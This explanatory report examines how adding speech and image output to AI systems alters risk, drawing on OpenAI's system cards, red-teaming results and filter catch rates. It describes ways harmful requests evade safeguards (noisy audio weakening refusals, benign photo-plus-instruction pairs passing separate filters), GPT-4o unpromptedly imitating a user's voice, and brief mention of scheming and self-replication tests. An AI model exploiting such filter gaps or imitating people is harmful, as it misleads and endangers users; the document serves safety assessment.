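# How a change of output type, such as text to images, alters an AI system's risks and when it calls for a new assessment

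## What an output type is and how it can change harm

An AI system's output type, or output modality, is the form in which it delivers its result: text, speech, image, video, action or biological sequence. Most people first encountered generative AI as a chatbot that returned text. Developers have since built systems that produce speech, images or video, operate a computer, or output DNA sequences, often by adding a new output type to a product already in use. When they do, the developer and the regulator have to decide whether the safety tests from the earlier version still apply.

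Developers publish the results of such tests in a system card, a report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. Several also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it does at each level of capability. Much of the testing was first developed for text. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a survey of the evaluations then public, found that 75% targeted text output, four evaluations covered audio and none covered video. The gap has since narrowed. For example, *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test requests) for systems that generate video with sound.

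If a developer lets a text-only chatbot produce pictures, the chatbot's output type changes. Its input type, the form of what people give it, may stay the same, since users can go on typing questions as before. A system's input type can also change while its output type stays the same. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on access to AI systems, lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as models that accept images but return only text and code.

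A model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, can extend beyond its output type. For example, a text-only chatbot can write code that another program renders as a simple drawing. An affordance is what a model has the means to do in its setting, through tools, access or distribution. If the developer adds a button that posts each new picture to a social network, the chatbot draws no better, but its pictures reach many more people.

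### A separate generator or a single network

The developer can add pictures in two ways. The chatbot can remain a text model that turns the user's request into a written prompt and passes it to a separate image generator, as ChatGPT did with DALL·E 3, OpenAI's earlier image model. Alternatively, one neural network can produce both words and pictures. OpenAI moved to this second design in March 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) ties new risks to the design because the system could now transform uploaded photographs and follow detailed instructions, including instructions for the lettering on a diagram.

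Some designs fall in between. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a small adapter connects a language model to an image generator. The language model passes the generator a short series of numerical codes instead of a sentence. This design trains quickly on little data, but the whole conversation has to pass through those few codes, so detail can be lost. A single network doesn't have this bottleneck but needs far more computing power to train.

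The choice of design affects how well safety training in text carries over to images. With a separate generator, the refusals a chatbot learned in text still offer some protection, because the chatbot can decline to write the prompt. But the generator may have had no such training, and anyone with direct access to it can bypass the chatbot's refusals. Using a single network doesn't guarantee that the text training also covers images. BAGEL, an open model built by Deng and colleagues, has one full set of parameters for text and for understanding images, and another for generating images. The two sets share information at every layer, but training that adjusts the first could leave the second largely unchanged.

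Researchers therefore have to measure refusal transfer, which is how reliably a model that has learned to refuse a request in one output type also refuses it in another. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that refusals carried over well from text to speech, but Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *UniSAFE* that nearly all the models they tested were more prone to unsafe results on image tasks than on text tasks.

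Filters depend on the design too. A text classifier can easily check a written prompt before any image is generated. In a single network, the request may be spread across an uploaded photograph, an earlier turn of the conversation and a short instruction, so that no one sentence contains it. The developer then relies more on an output filter, a separate classifier or model that checks a finished output and can block it before the user sees it. In practice, developers use both kinds of filter, and products don't always fit neatly into one design. OpenAI calls GPT-4o's image output native but also describes the chat model as calling an image tool, and classifiers can stop the request at that step.

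### Routes from output type to harm

Some outputs cause harm even if nobody believes them or acts on them. A photorealistic sexual image of a real person injures that person as soon as someone makes and shares it. A text-only chatbot could write a sexual story about the same person, which may also be abusive, but it could not show the person's face and body. Solaiman and colleagues use intimate images made without consent as their example of an attack that one modality is more prone to than others, and they say each modality needs its own monitoring and safeguards.

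A picture can also serve as false evidence. If a chatbot writes that a mayor took a bribe, the reader has only a claim to weigh, but a generated photograph of the mayor taking an envelope looks like proof. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 acknowledges that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places and events.

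The risk of an AI system imitating a person comes mainly from speech output. A scammer can use a cloned voice to phone someone's relative and ask for money, and the relative has little time to check who is calling. A model can also imitate a voice without its developer intending it. While testing GPT-4o's voice output, OpenAI saw rare cases in which the model began imitating the user's voice unprompted.

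The output type may also change how the same content affects people's feelings and trust. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech because it may be more evocative than the same words in writing, and warned that a humanlike voice could lead people to trust a model's mistakes. The company presented both ideas as conjectures. They are plausible, but they need testing for each output type because intuition is a poor guide to which medium moves people.

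When an AI system's output is an action, it can cause harm before anyone reviews it. Someone who gets a bad command from a text chatbot can read it, doubt it and decide not to run it, but a system that runs the command itself may delete files before anyone looks. Learning to draw adds almost none of this risk to the example chatbot, because a person still has to view a picture for it to have an effect.

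Finally, a new output can slip past filters that developers built for text. A filter that works on words may miss instructions for making a toxin if they appear in an infographic instead of a paragraph. For Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures of this kind. The expert judged a limited number accurate enough that they might help a novice, and the company wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy. Lee and colleagues describe a related weakness in filters that check a photograph and an instruction separately. Each can be harmless alone, so the filter passes both, but together they can produce a harmful picture.

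Some changes of output type add little risk, and some lower it. Image models cannot write and run code, so OpenAI saw no evidence that Images 2.0 posed a meaningful risk of scaled-up cyberattacks. In its 2024 tests of political persuasion, the company rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk and its text as marginally medium risk. The comparison is loose because the text study measured opinions on selected political topics, while the voice study measured hypothetical party preferences.

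### Judging the output or judging the use

Specialists disagree about whether a risk assessment should start with the output. Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for starting there in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*. They wrote the paper to inform P3396, a recommended practice on AI risk in preparation at the IEEE, an engineers' association that issues technical standards. The paper is not a standard and represents only its authors' views. IEEE approved the P3396 project in September 2023, and AI Standards Hub's *IEEE P3396* page, last updated in June 2025, still listed it at the pre-draft stage.

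Tong and colleagues define risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. They separate process risk, which comes from how people build and run a system, from outcome risk, which comes from what the system produces. They give priority to outcome risk because a perfectly transparent model can still generate harmful content, and a carelessly built one may do little damage if its outputs are benign. They sort outputs into four categories.

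| Category | Example | Main outcome risks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-level information | A deepfake video | Deception, damage to reputation, distress |
| Knowledge-level information | An answer to a factual question | Misinformation, and bad decisions that follow from it |
| Decision or action plan | Medical advice, a loan decision | Physical harm, financial loss, discrimination |
| Control tokens | A password, a command sequence | Security breaches, unauthorised actions |

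Some rules sort AI by field of application, such as education or biometric identification, rather than by output type. Critics say these rules cover harmless systems and miss harmful ones. Sorting by output also helps to show who can prevent the harm. For a deepfake, the developer can add watermarks, and the company that runs the service can forbid pictures of people who have not consented. For medical advice, much of the responsibility for preventing harm falls on the hospital that uses the system.

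However, the four categories classify information by what it does, not by its form, so they do not correspond to output types. Tong and colleagues classify text that describes events as perception-level, along with images and video. An infographic on mixing chemicals is an action plan in picture form. A text-only chatbot can already produce all four categories, so on a strict reading, adding image generation introduces no new category. The scheme can help assessors consider which harms to look for, but it is not a reliable way to detect a change in form.

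In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the rival view that safety depends on the context of use. Their main example is the phishing email. Its text is ordinary, perhaps a note about a deadline with a link to click, and the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use the output, for instance in email scanners.

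Other fields support this view. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* goes further. It argues that harm arises from the interaction of people, institutions and technology, and uses image-based sexual abuse as its worked example. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards do belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

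The disagreement is about whether anyone can recognise an output as harmful without knowing its use. This is possible for sexual images of children, an exception Narayanan and Kapoor grant. They first listed intimate images of adults as another exception, then withdrew it after a reader objected that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, whereas a refusal to write any email is hard to justify. Output type therefore affects how much legitimate use a developer must give up to prevent harm, even if it doesn't determine whether a given output is harmful.

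### Three questions for any change of output

Anyone judging a particular change of output type has to establish which harms grew and which did not, how the difference was measured, and what, if anything, required the assessment.

Marginal risk is the risk a change adds to what the earlier system, or other available tools, already made possible, so measuring it requires a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea for openly released models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) sets out their method in six steps. The analyst first names the threat, then establishes the risk and the defences that exist without the new models. After that, the analyst looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and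 assumptions.

The choice of baseline can determine the result. The example chatbot's ability to fake a photograph is entirely new compared with what its text-only version could do, but it may add little to what anyone can already do with existing image generators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends the wider comparison, with the risks society already knows from earlier technologies such as search engines. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI compared GPT-4o's image output mainly with that of its own earlier image models.

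Developers often test a new input or output type by adapting a test written for text. OpenAI turned written test questions into synthetic speech, played them to GPT-4o and in most cases scored a transcript of the spoken reply. This method takes few resources and allows a direct comparison with text, but a transcript leaves out what the new output type added, such as tone of voice and background sound. OpenAI needed separate classifiers to detect when the model spoke in the wrong voice.

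The third question concerns the trigger, which is an event or condition that requires a new or updated risk assessment under a rule or policy. A trigger might be a new model, a jump in measured capability or a change in how people use the product. It may apply to the product or to the underlying model. EU law, for instance, attaches duties to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and adds further duties for the most capable, which it classes as having systemic risk. A new output type can be introduced without meeting any trigger. When GPT-4o gained native image output in March 2025, OpenAI ran many tests on the images, but noted that under its framework for severe risks the launch "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond those it had already run for GPT-4o.

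## Speech: the assessment of GPT-4o's voice in 2024

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the public version answered only in text, although the model could already produce speech. OpenAI had trained a single neural network on text, images and audio, so GPT-4o could answer a spoken question aloud without first converting it to text. OpenAI reported an average response time to speech of 320 milliseconds, about as fast as a person replies in conversation. The company held back the voice feature for further testing, then released it to a small group of users as Advanced Voice Mode and published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024.

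OpenAI presented the card as part of voluntary commitments it had made to the White House. Its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place.

People were already using GPT-4o in text, so OpenAI could compare two output types of the same model. The comparison is imperfect because audio input arrived along with audio output. Two of the six risks in the card's main table come from audio input and would exist even if GPT-4o replied only in writing. The model might identify a stranger by voice, or guess at traits such as a speaker's intelligence. OpenAI trained the model against both, and correct refusals to identify a speaker rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The other four risks concern the content or sound of the model's speech.

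### Four phases of outside testing

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find the faults first. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages in total. They worked from early March to late June 2024, starting before the text release and continuing for weeks after it.

| Phase | Testers | Input | Output | Conditions |
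|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Early versions, single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Early safeguards, some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Improved safeguards, longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Near-final versions, live conversation in the iPhone app |

The testers used an internal tool for the first three phases. In the fourth, they talked to the model in real time through the app, as customers would. That phase matters most for speech because people interrupt, cough and talk over background noise, which an exchange of prepared messages doesn't reproduce. Red teamers were still testing the version for outside developers when the system card came out.

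OpenAI turned what the red teamers had found into measurements. For example, the red teamers' recordings in several languages showed that a filter for checking the model's voice worked better in some languages than in others. The red teamers also got GPT-4o to repeat false claims aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. Text models had done this for years, but some testers worried that the same claims would be more convincing in an emotional voice.

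### Turning written tests into spoken ones

Red teaming can show that a fault exists, but is a poor way to measure how often it occurs. To measure that, OpenAI mostly used written tests, converting each question to speech with Voice Engine, its speech-synthesis system. It then transcribed GPT-4o's spoken replies and graded the transcripts with the classifier it already used for written answers.

If GPT-4o refuses a written request for help with a crime but explains the method when it hears the same request, the transcript will show the difference. Because the question and the grader stay the same, a much lower score for speech would suggest that safety training in text had not carried over.

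OpenAI found no large fall from text to audio, but it published two conflicting sets of figures. The PDF version of the card gives the rate of safe answers as 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio, but its appendix and the web version give 0.99 and 1.0. The rates of answering harmless requests instead of refusing them also differ, at 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio in one set and 0.89 and 0.91 in the other. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy.

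Both sets support the conclusion that refusals transferred well. Speech was slightly less safe than text in one set and slightly safer in the other, but OpenAI does not say how many questions it used, so a gap of one or two points means little. In the appendix's breakdown by type of harm, the widest gap is for non-violent crime, where the model scored 0.97 in text and 1.0 in audio.

Converting written test questions to speech can cause problems. Equations and code convert badly, so OpenAI dropped or reworded questions that contained them. When GPT-4o gave a wrong answer, the cause could be that Voice Engine had misread the question. Synthetic voices are also clearer than most callers' voices. OpenAI checked for one kind of variation by repeating some tests with 27 English voices from speakers in many countries, and found no difference in safety behaviour. It did not run the same check in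 other languages.

Noise is a more serious concern. OpenAI saw "anecdotal evidence" that GPT-4o's safety behaviour weakened with poor recordings, background noise or echoes, or when someone interrupted the model, but it gave no rate for these failures. The results of the converted tests therefore apply to clear audio, and people who use a voice assistant in a car or a kitchen will often be harder to hear.

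A transcript-based check of the output will miss a threatening tone, a gunshot or a reply in somebody else's voice if the words are harmless. Image tests that reuse text questions have a related weakness.

### Imitated voices and voice fraud

OpenAI published a recording of one of the rare cases in which GPT-4o imitated the voice of its user, in this case a red teamer. The model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI linked some of these episodes to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, which the app can record when someone coughs or uses hands-free mode while driving. Such messages are common in live audio but rare in typed chat.

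This risk is specific to speech output. If a text chatbot wrongly writes the user's next line, it confuses the user but doesn't copy anyone's voice.

OpenAI responded by training GPT-4o to speak only in preset voices, made with voice actors, and by adding an output filter. The filter compares the voice with the chosen preset while the model is still talking, and ends the conversation if they don't match. In OpenAI's tests, it caught every deviation (a recall of 1.0). Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 across a sample of other languages, so roughly one alarm in every 20 to 25 ended a conversation in which the voice had not deviated.

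The test samples included other preset voices, recordings of people, and clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt. Perfect recall on that range of samples is good evidence that the filter works against accidental imitation. But the result is OpenAI's own, and it covers only deviations that the company considered meaningful.

Deliberate imitation is the larger worry for the public. OpenAI did not let users upload a clip of a person's voice for GPT-4o to copy, and it used the preset voices and the filter to prevent such cloning. GPT-4o therefore added little to the risk of voice cloning in 2024, since a criminal who wanted a particular person's voice would have done better with another tool. The safeguards do less against a scam that works with any plausible voice, such as a call from someone posing as a bank clerk.

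Official figures do not show how much cloned voices have added to fraud. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, but that total covers impersonation by phone, email, text message and other means, with or without AI. In May 2025 the FBI warned that unknown people were imitating senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages. The warning gives no estimate of the losses, and neither source links losses to GPT-4o.

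### Erotic speech, violent speech and other sounds

OpenAI restricts erotic and violent speech by running a classifier on a transcript of the user's spoken request and blocking the reply if the request contains erotic or violent language. For other forbidden content, such as instructions for a crime, OpenAI checks transcripts of both the request and the reply.

These filters check only words. In a footnote, OpenAI says it did not design the restriction to cover nonverbal sounds such as an erotic moan, a violent scream or gunshots, though it had some evidence that GPT-4o tends to refuse requests for sound effects. The safeguard is therefore a poor match for OpenAI's concern about how speech affects a listener, because it does not check how the output sounds.

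To address copyright, OpenAI instead built filters that detect music in the model's output, and during the limited release it instructed GPT-4o not to sing at all. Filtering sound itself was evidently feasible in 2024, at least for music.

### Severe risks tested in text

At the time, the Preparedness Framework covered four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's text in all four categories but its speech only in persuasion. The model was rated low risk in the other three. After the text-only release, two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assessed its capacity for autonomous action and scheming against its overseers.

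Leaving speech out of the cyberattack assessment was reasonable, because hacking consists of writing commands and reading the output, and speaking aloud seems unlikely to help. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 hacking challenges and standard security tools. With ten attempts at each challenge, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. Leaving speech out was also reasonable for autonomy, where GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of tasks that required it to set up and run copies of AI systems on other computers.

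It is harder to judge whether text-only testing was enough for biological threats. OpenAI asked experts and novices questions about each stage of creating a biological threat and randomly assigned them to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained to answer without refusing. The research version showed how much help the model's knowledge could give without refusals. This answers one objection to text-only testing, which is that background noise might make the spoken model drop a refusal.

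However, the participants answered questions rather than doing laboratory work. Someone with both hands busy at a bench might get more from live spoken guidance than from text, but OpenAI didn't test this. It was more cautious about medicine, where it ran 22 written tests of clinical knowledge and said that further work was needed to establish whether the results would hold in audio. The same caution applies to biology, although the low score in text left some margin for error.

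The framework's categories left a larger gap. Impersonation fraud and emotional dependence are among the harms that speech seems most likely to increase, but neither had its own category. A regulator can't infer from a low rating for cyberattacks or biological weapons that these risks are also low.

### Persuasion by text and by voice

Persuasion was the only severe risk OpenAI examined in both text and speech, and it used a different study for each. In the text study, participants read articles by GPT-4o or exchanged messages with it on selected political topics. OpenAI compared the resulting change in their opinions with the change produced by professional writers' articles. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. This put text marginally into the medium risk category under thresholds that OpenAI had registered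 in advance.

The voice study had over 3,800 participants, all in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Some listened to a recorded clip made by GPT-4o or a person. Others had a conversation with GPT-4o or another person. OpenAI then measured the change in their hypothetical party preferences.

| Format | Effect of GPT-4o | Effect of a human | GPT-4o as a share of human effect | GPT-4o after a week | Human after a week |
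|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% | −0.72% | 1.19% |
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% | 0.82% | 1.78% |

People were more persuasive than GPT-4o in both recordings and conversations, so OpenAI rated the voice's persuasion risk as low. Human speakers were more persuasive in conversation than in a recording, but GPT-4o was not. Most of the effect on listeners' opinions had disappeared a week later for both the human speakers and the model. OpenAI debriefed participants with arguments for the other side only after the follow-up survey, so the debriefing cannot explain the decline.

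The two studies don't show that GPT-4o persuades less well aloud than in writing. They asked about different things and used different human competitors, professional writers for text and human speakers for voice. To isolate the effect of the output type, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen groups the same arguments in written or spoken form, then ask everyone the same questions. A similar design would work for video.

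The study also leaves out some of the situations that worried the red teamers. OpenAI did not report separate results for emotional delivery. The study used a preset voice rather than the voice of a candidate or family member, and tested single clips and conversations rather than months of daily contact with an assistant. OpenAI later removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, so its newer voice models have no comparable rating.

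### Emotional reliance

In 2024 OpenAI discussed emotional reliance on GPT-4o but did not measure it. During early testing, some users spoke to the model as though they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought a humanlike voice might encourage such feelings, and that people could become more dependent on a model that also remembered details and carried out tasks. It also thought the model might help lonely people, and it promised further study.

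The following year, researchers from OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

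The results for voice were mixed. At first, people in the voice groups seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. That advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. In every group, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less with other people. Fang and colleagues assigned the output type but let participants decide how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

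On this evidence, the amount of use deserves at least as much attention as the output type. OpenAI now routinely tests text models for emotional reliance too. When it released GPT-5.1, it said it had added the subject to its baseline pre-deployment tests. Those tests grade the model's replies for signs that they encourage unhealthy attachment. They cannot show whether users become attached over the following months, because that requires studying the users.

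### OpenAI's speech models in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a speech model for companies that build voice products. It can use several software tools during a conversation and adjust its tone, for example by sounding sympathetic to a frustrated customer. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) reports gains in capability, including a 15.2% higher score than its predecessor on a test of reasoning from audio. It also describes classifiers that monitor live sessions and can halt a conversation, but it gives no safety scores, so an outsider can't judge how well they work. Developers must also tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is already obvious.

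There is much more evidence for GPT-Live-1, which replaced the models behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026. It can listen and speak at the same time, and it hands difficult work to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two new sets of tests for speech. The first uses recordings of real conversations, with personal details removed, from users who had agreed to share them. For the second, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to synthetic speech, much as it had converted existing test questions in 2024.

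| Category | Real recordings: older model | Real recordings: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech: older model | Synthetic speech: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Higher scores mean safer responses. OpenAI concentrated on requests that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. This choice also tends to make the newer model look better, because the requests were not chosen to target its own weak points.

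The two methods gave consistent results on illicit behaviour and self-harm, but not on emotional reliance. On synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 improved from 0.72 to 0.91. On real recordings, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which OpenAI says was not a statistically significant change. The company explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that users may keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. A developer with only the synthetic results would have reported a clear improvement that the real recordings do not confirm. OpenAI's converted tests of 2024 used only synthetic speech, so their reassuring scores are weaker evidence about harms that build up over a conversation than about plain requests for help with a crime.

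The newer tests still provide little information about sound. OpenAI transcribed the real recordings before generating and grading the replies, and it does not specify whether the model received the original audio. It reports no score for tone of voice. Red teamers did test GPT-Live-1 with childlike voices, distorted audio, and attempts at impersonation and scams. They worked without the finished product's filters, so their results reflect the model's own training. OpenAI says the model already complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation but needed more work on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

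OpenAI based its assessment of severe risks mainly on what GPT-Live-1 cannot do. The model cannot run code, has few tools of its own, and is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's text models. OpenAI therefore skipped the tests for AI self-improvement and concluded that GPT-Live-1, working alone, could not plausibly reach the "high" level in any tracked category. When it hands work to a stronger model, that model's safeguards apply. Relying on GPT-Live-1's limits is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, provided those limits stay in place. OpenAI said it would reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before giving the model more tools.

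Two months later OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, published in September 2026, offers them custom voices and a connection to the telephone network. In 2024 OpenAI had relied on a short list of preset voices to prevent impersonation. The output type is still speech, but a custom voice on a telephone line comes much closer to the conditions of voice fraud. By late 2026 OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed a system card for an updated model, GPT-Live-1.1. The July card's explicit promise to reassess applied to cybersecurity and new tools, and did not mention new voices or telephone access.

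## Images: OpenAI's assessments of ChatGPT's image output, 2025 to 2026

When GPT-4o replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's image generator in March 2025, OpenAI described the risks in an addendum to GPT-4o's system card. It published new system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 in September 2026. By then, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image tools, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

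Each card compares the new model with OpenAI's previous image models. That is a reasonable way to decide what to test next, but the baseline shifts with every release, and none of the three cards assesses the total change since ChatGPT produced only text.

### GPT-4o's images compared with DALL·E

In the addendum, OpenAI named three abilities that set GPT-4o apart from the DALL·E models: altering uploaded photographs, producing pictures that pass for photographs, and following detailed prompts, including those for text and diagrams. Without safeguards, someone could use the first two to fake a damaging picture of a real person, and the third to get illustrated instructions for making a weapon.

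Some of the added risk also came from a change in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had tried to stop DALL·E from depicting any public figure, but it allowed GPT-4o to depict adult public figures unless they opted out, subject to the usual limits on violent, hateful and erotic images.

GPT-4o's images showed less demographic bias than DALL·E 3's, but such bias is harder to avoid in pictures than in text. A chatbot that writes a story about a doctor can leave the doctor's sex and skin colour unstated, while a picture usually has to show them. When OpenAI requested pictures of individuals without specifying either, DALL·E 3 drew men 86% of the time and GPT-4o 79%. The share of individuals that OpenAI's test classed as white fell from 90% with DALL·E 3 to 67% with GPT-4o.

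OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for ChatGPT's image output. If someone uploads a photograph of a councillor and asks ChatGPT to put an envelope of cash in her hand, a prompt check examines the request before generation starts, and an input check examines the photograph. If both allow the request, an output filter examines the finished picture. The filter includes a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to apply its content policies.

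The input check matters most for photographs of children. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic photographs of minors, and it built a classifier to recognise such images. The classifier caught 97% of the realistic images of children in a test set. Its precision was 80%, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to classify people as children when their age was in doubt.

In 2025 the chat model could also refuse a request before any of these layers applied. OpenAI measured results with and without that refusal, using prompts from three sources.

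| Source of prompts | Safe results, filters only | Safe results, filters and chat refusals | Acceptable requests not refused, filters only | Acceptable requests not refused, filters and chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red teaming | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals raised the safety score by 1.6 percentage points but also blocked another 8.5% of acceptable requests. On the real-world prompts, they made little difference to either score. A developer can nearly always lower the rate of unsafe pictures by blocking more requests, so an unsafe rate is hard to judge without a rate of wrongful refusals, which the two 2026 cards don't include.

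OpenAI had listed diagrams among the new risks, but its evidence on them was limited. The red teamers' set contained only 25 examples about instructions for illicit activities, compared with 1,266 about violent, abusive or hateful pictures. OpenAI added 309 synthetic examples, on which the full set of safeguards scored 97.7%.

In December 2025 OpenAI released an intermediate model, Images 1.5, which was better at keeping a person's appearance consistent across a series of edits. This consistency is useful both for trying on clothes in a photograph and for making fake photographs. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (OpenAI, 2025), the launch announcement, contains no safety results, and the card for Images 2.0 cites it when referring to the 1.5 release.

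### Images 2.0 and its two modes

OpenAI compared the risks of Images 2.0 with those of both earlier releases and singled out more convincing deepfakes. The model was also much better at rendering dense text. Its instant mode generates an image directly, while its thinking mode reasons about the request first, can search the web, and can produce several images from one prompt.

OpenAI tested both modes with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Thinking mode produced so few on the first run that the company repeated the prompts, for a total of 6,944 attempts. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. It then worked out which of the forbidden pictures each layer of protection would have caught.

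| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0% of attempts) | 464 (6.7% of attempts) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3% of violating images) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all attempts | 0.87% | 0.84% |

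The filters caught 96.1% of violating images in instant mode and 87.5% in thinking mode, but in both modes users would have seen a violating image in a little under 0.9% of attempts. In instant mode, 22.0% of attempts produced a violating image, and the filters missed 3.9% of those images. In thinking mode, only 6.7% of attempts produced one, but the filters missed 12.5%.

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violating images to training the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, an approach it calls safe completions. The company does not say why the filters then caught a smaller share of the violating images that remained. Per 1,000 attempts, instant mode made 220 violating images and the filters caught 211 of them. Thinking mode made 67 and the filters caught 58. In both modes, between eight and nine got past the filters. The training therefore removed about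 153 violating images per 1,000 attempts, but in net terms the filters would have caught almost all of them anyway, which may explain why their catch rate fell.

The most likely reason is that blatant requests are easy for both the model and the filters to recognise, so once the model handles those itself, the filters are left with fewer and harder cases. The prompt layer's catch rate fell furthest, which suggests that the remaining violations more often began with an innocent-looking request. Another possible reason is that thinking mode expands a short prompt and adds material from the web, so the forbidden element could enter after the user's own words had passed the check. OpenAI's figures do not distinguish between the two explanations.

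The image layer alone would have missed 87 violating images in instant mode and 107 in thinking mode. Adding the prompt layer cut those numbers to 27 and 58. Twenty-seven missed images are too few to estimate instant mode's miss rate precisely, and the true rate on prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.3%. The data cannot show which mode is safer for the user.

They do show that instant mode depends much more on its filters than thinking mode does. Instant mode also has the wider audience, because free users got it at launch while OpenAI reserved thinking mode for paying subscribers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*.

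### Images 2.5 by type of content

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) identifies the same new risk as the previous card, in almost the same words. Neither card measures how often people mistake the generated images for photographs. OpenAI advertised Images 2.5 as better at preserving the likeness of people in a user's reference photographs, which is directly relevant to deepfakes.

OpenAI added a check that considers the uploaded image and the prompt together. This addresses the weakness that Lee and colleagues described in filters that check the two separately. In the example of the councillor, neither her photograph nor the words "add an envelope of cash" would look suspicious on its own.

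OpenAI tested two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and ran Images 2.0 on the same prompts for comparison. It sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked requests, and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user.

| Type of request | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe, shown | Flare: unsafe, shown | Images 2.0: unsafe, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
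| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
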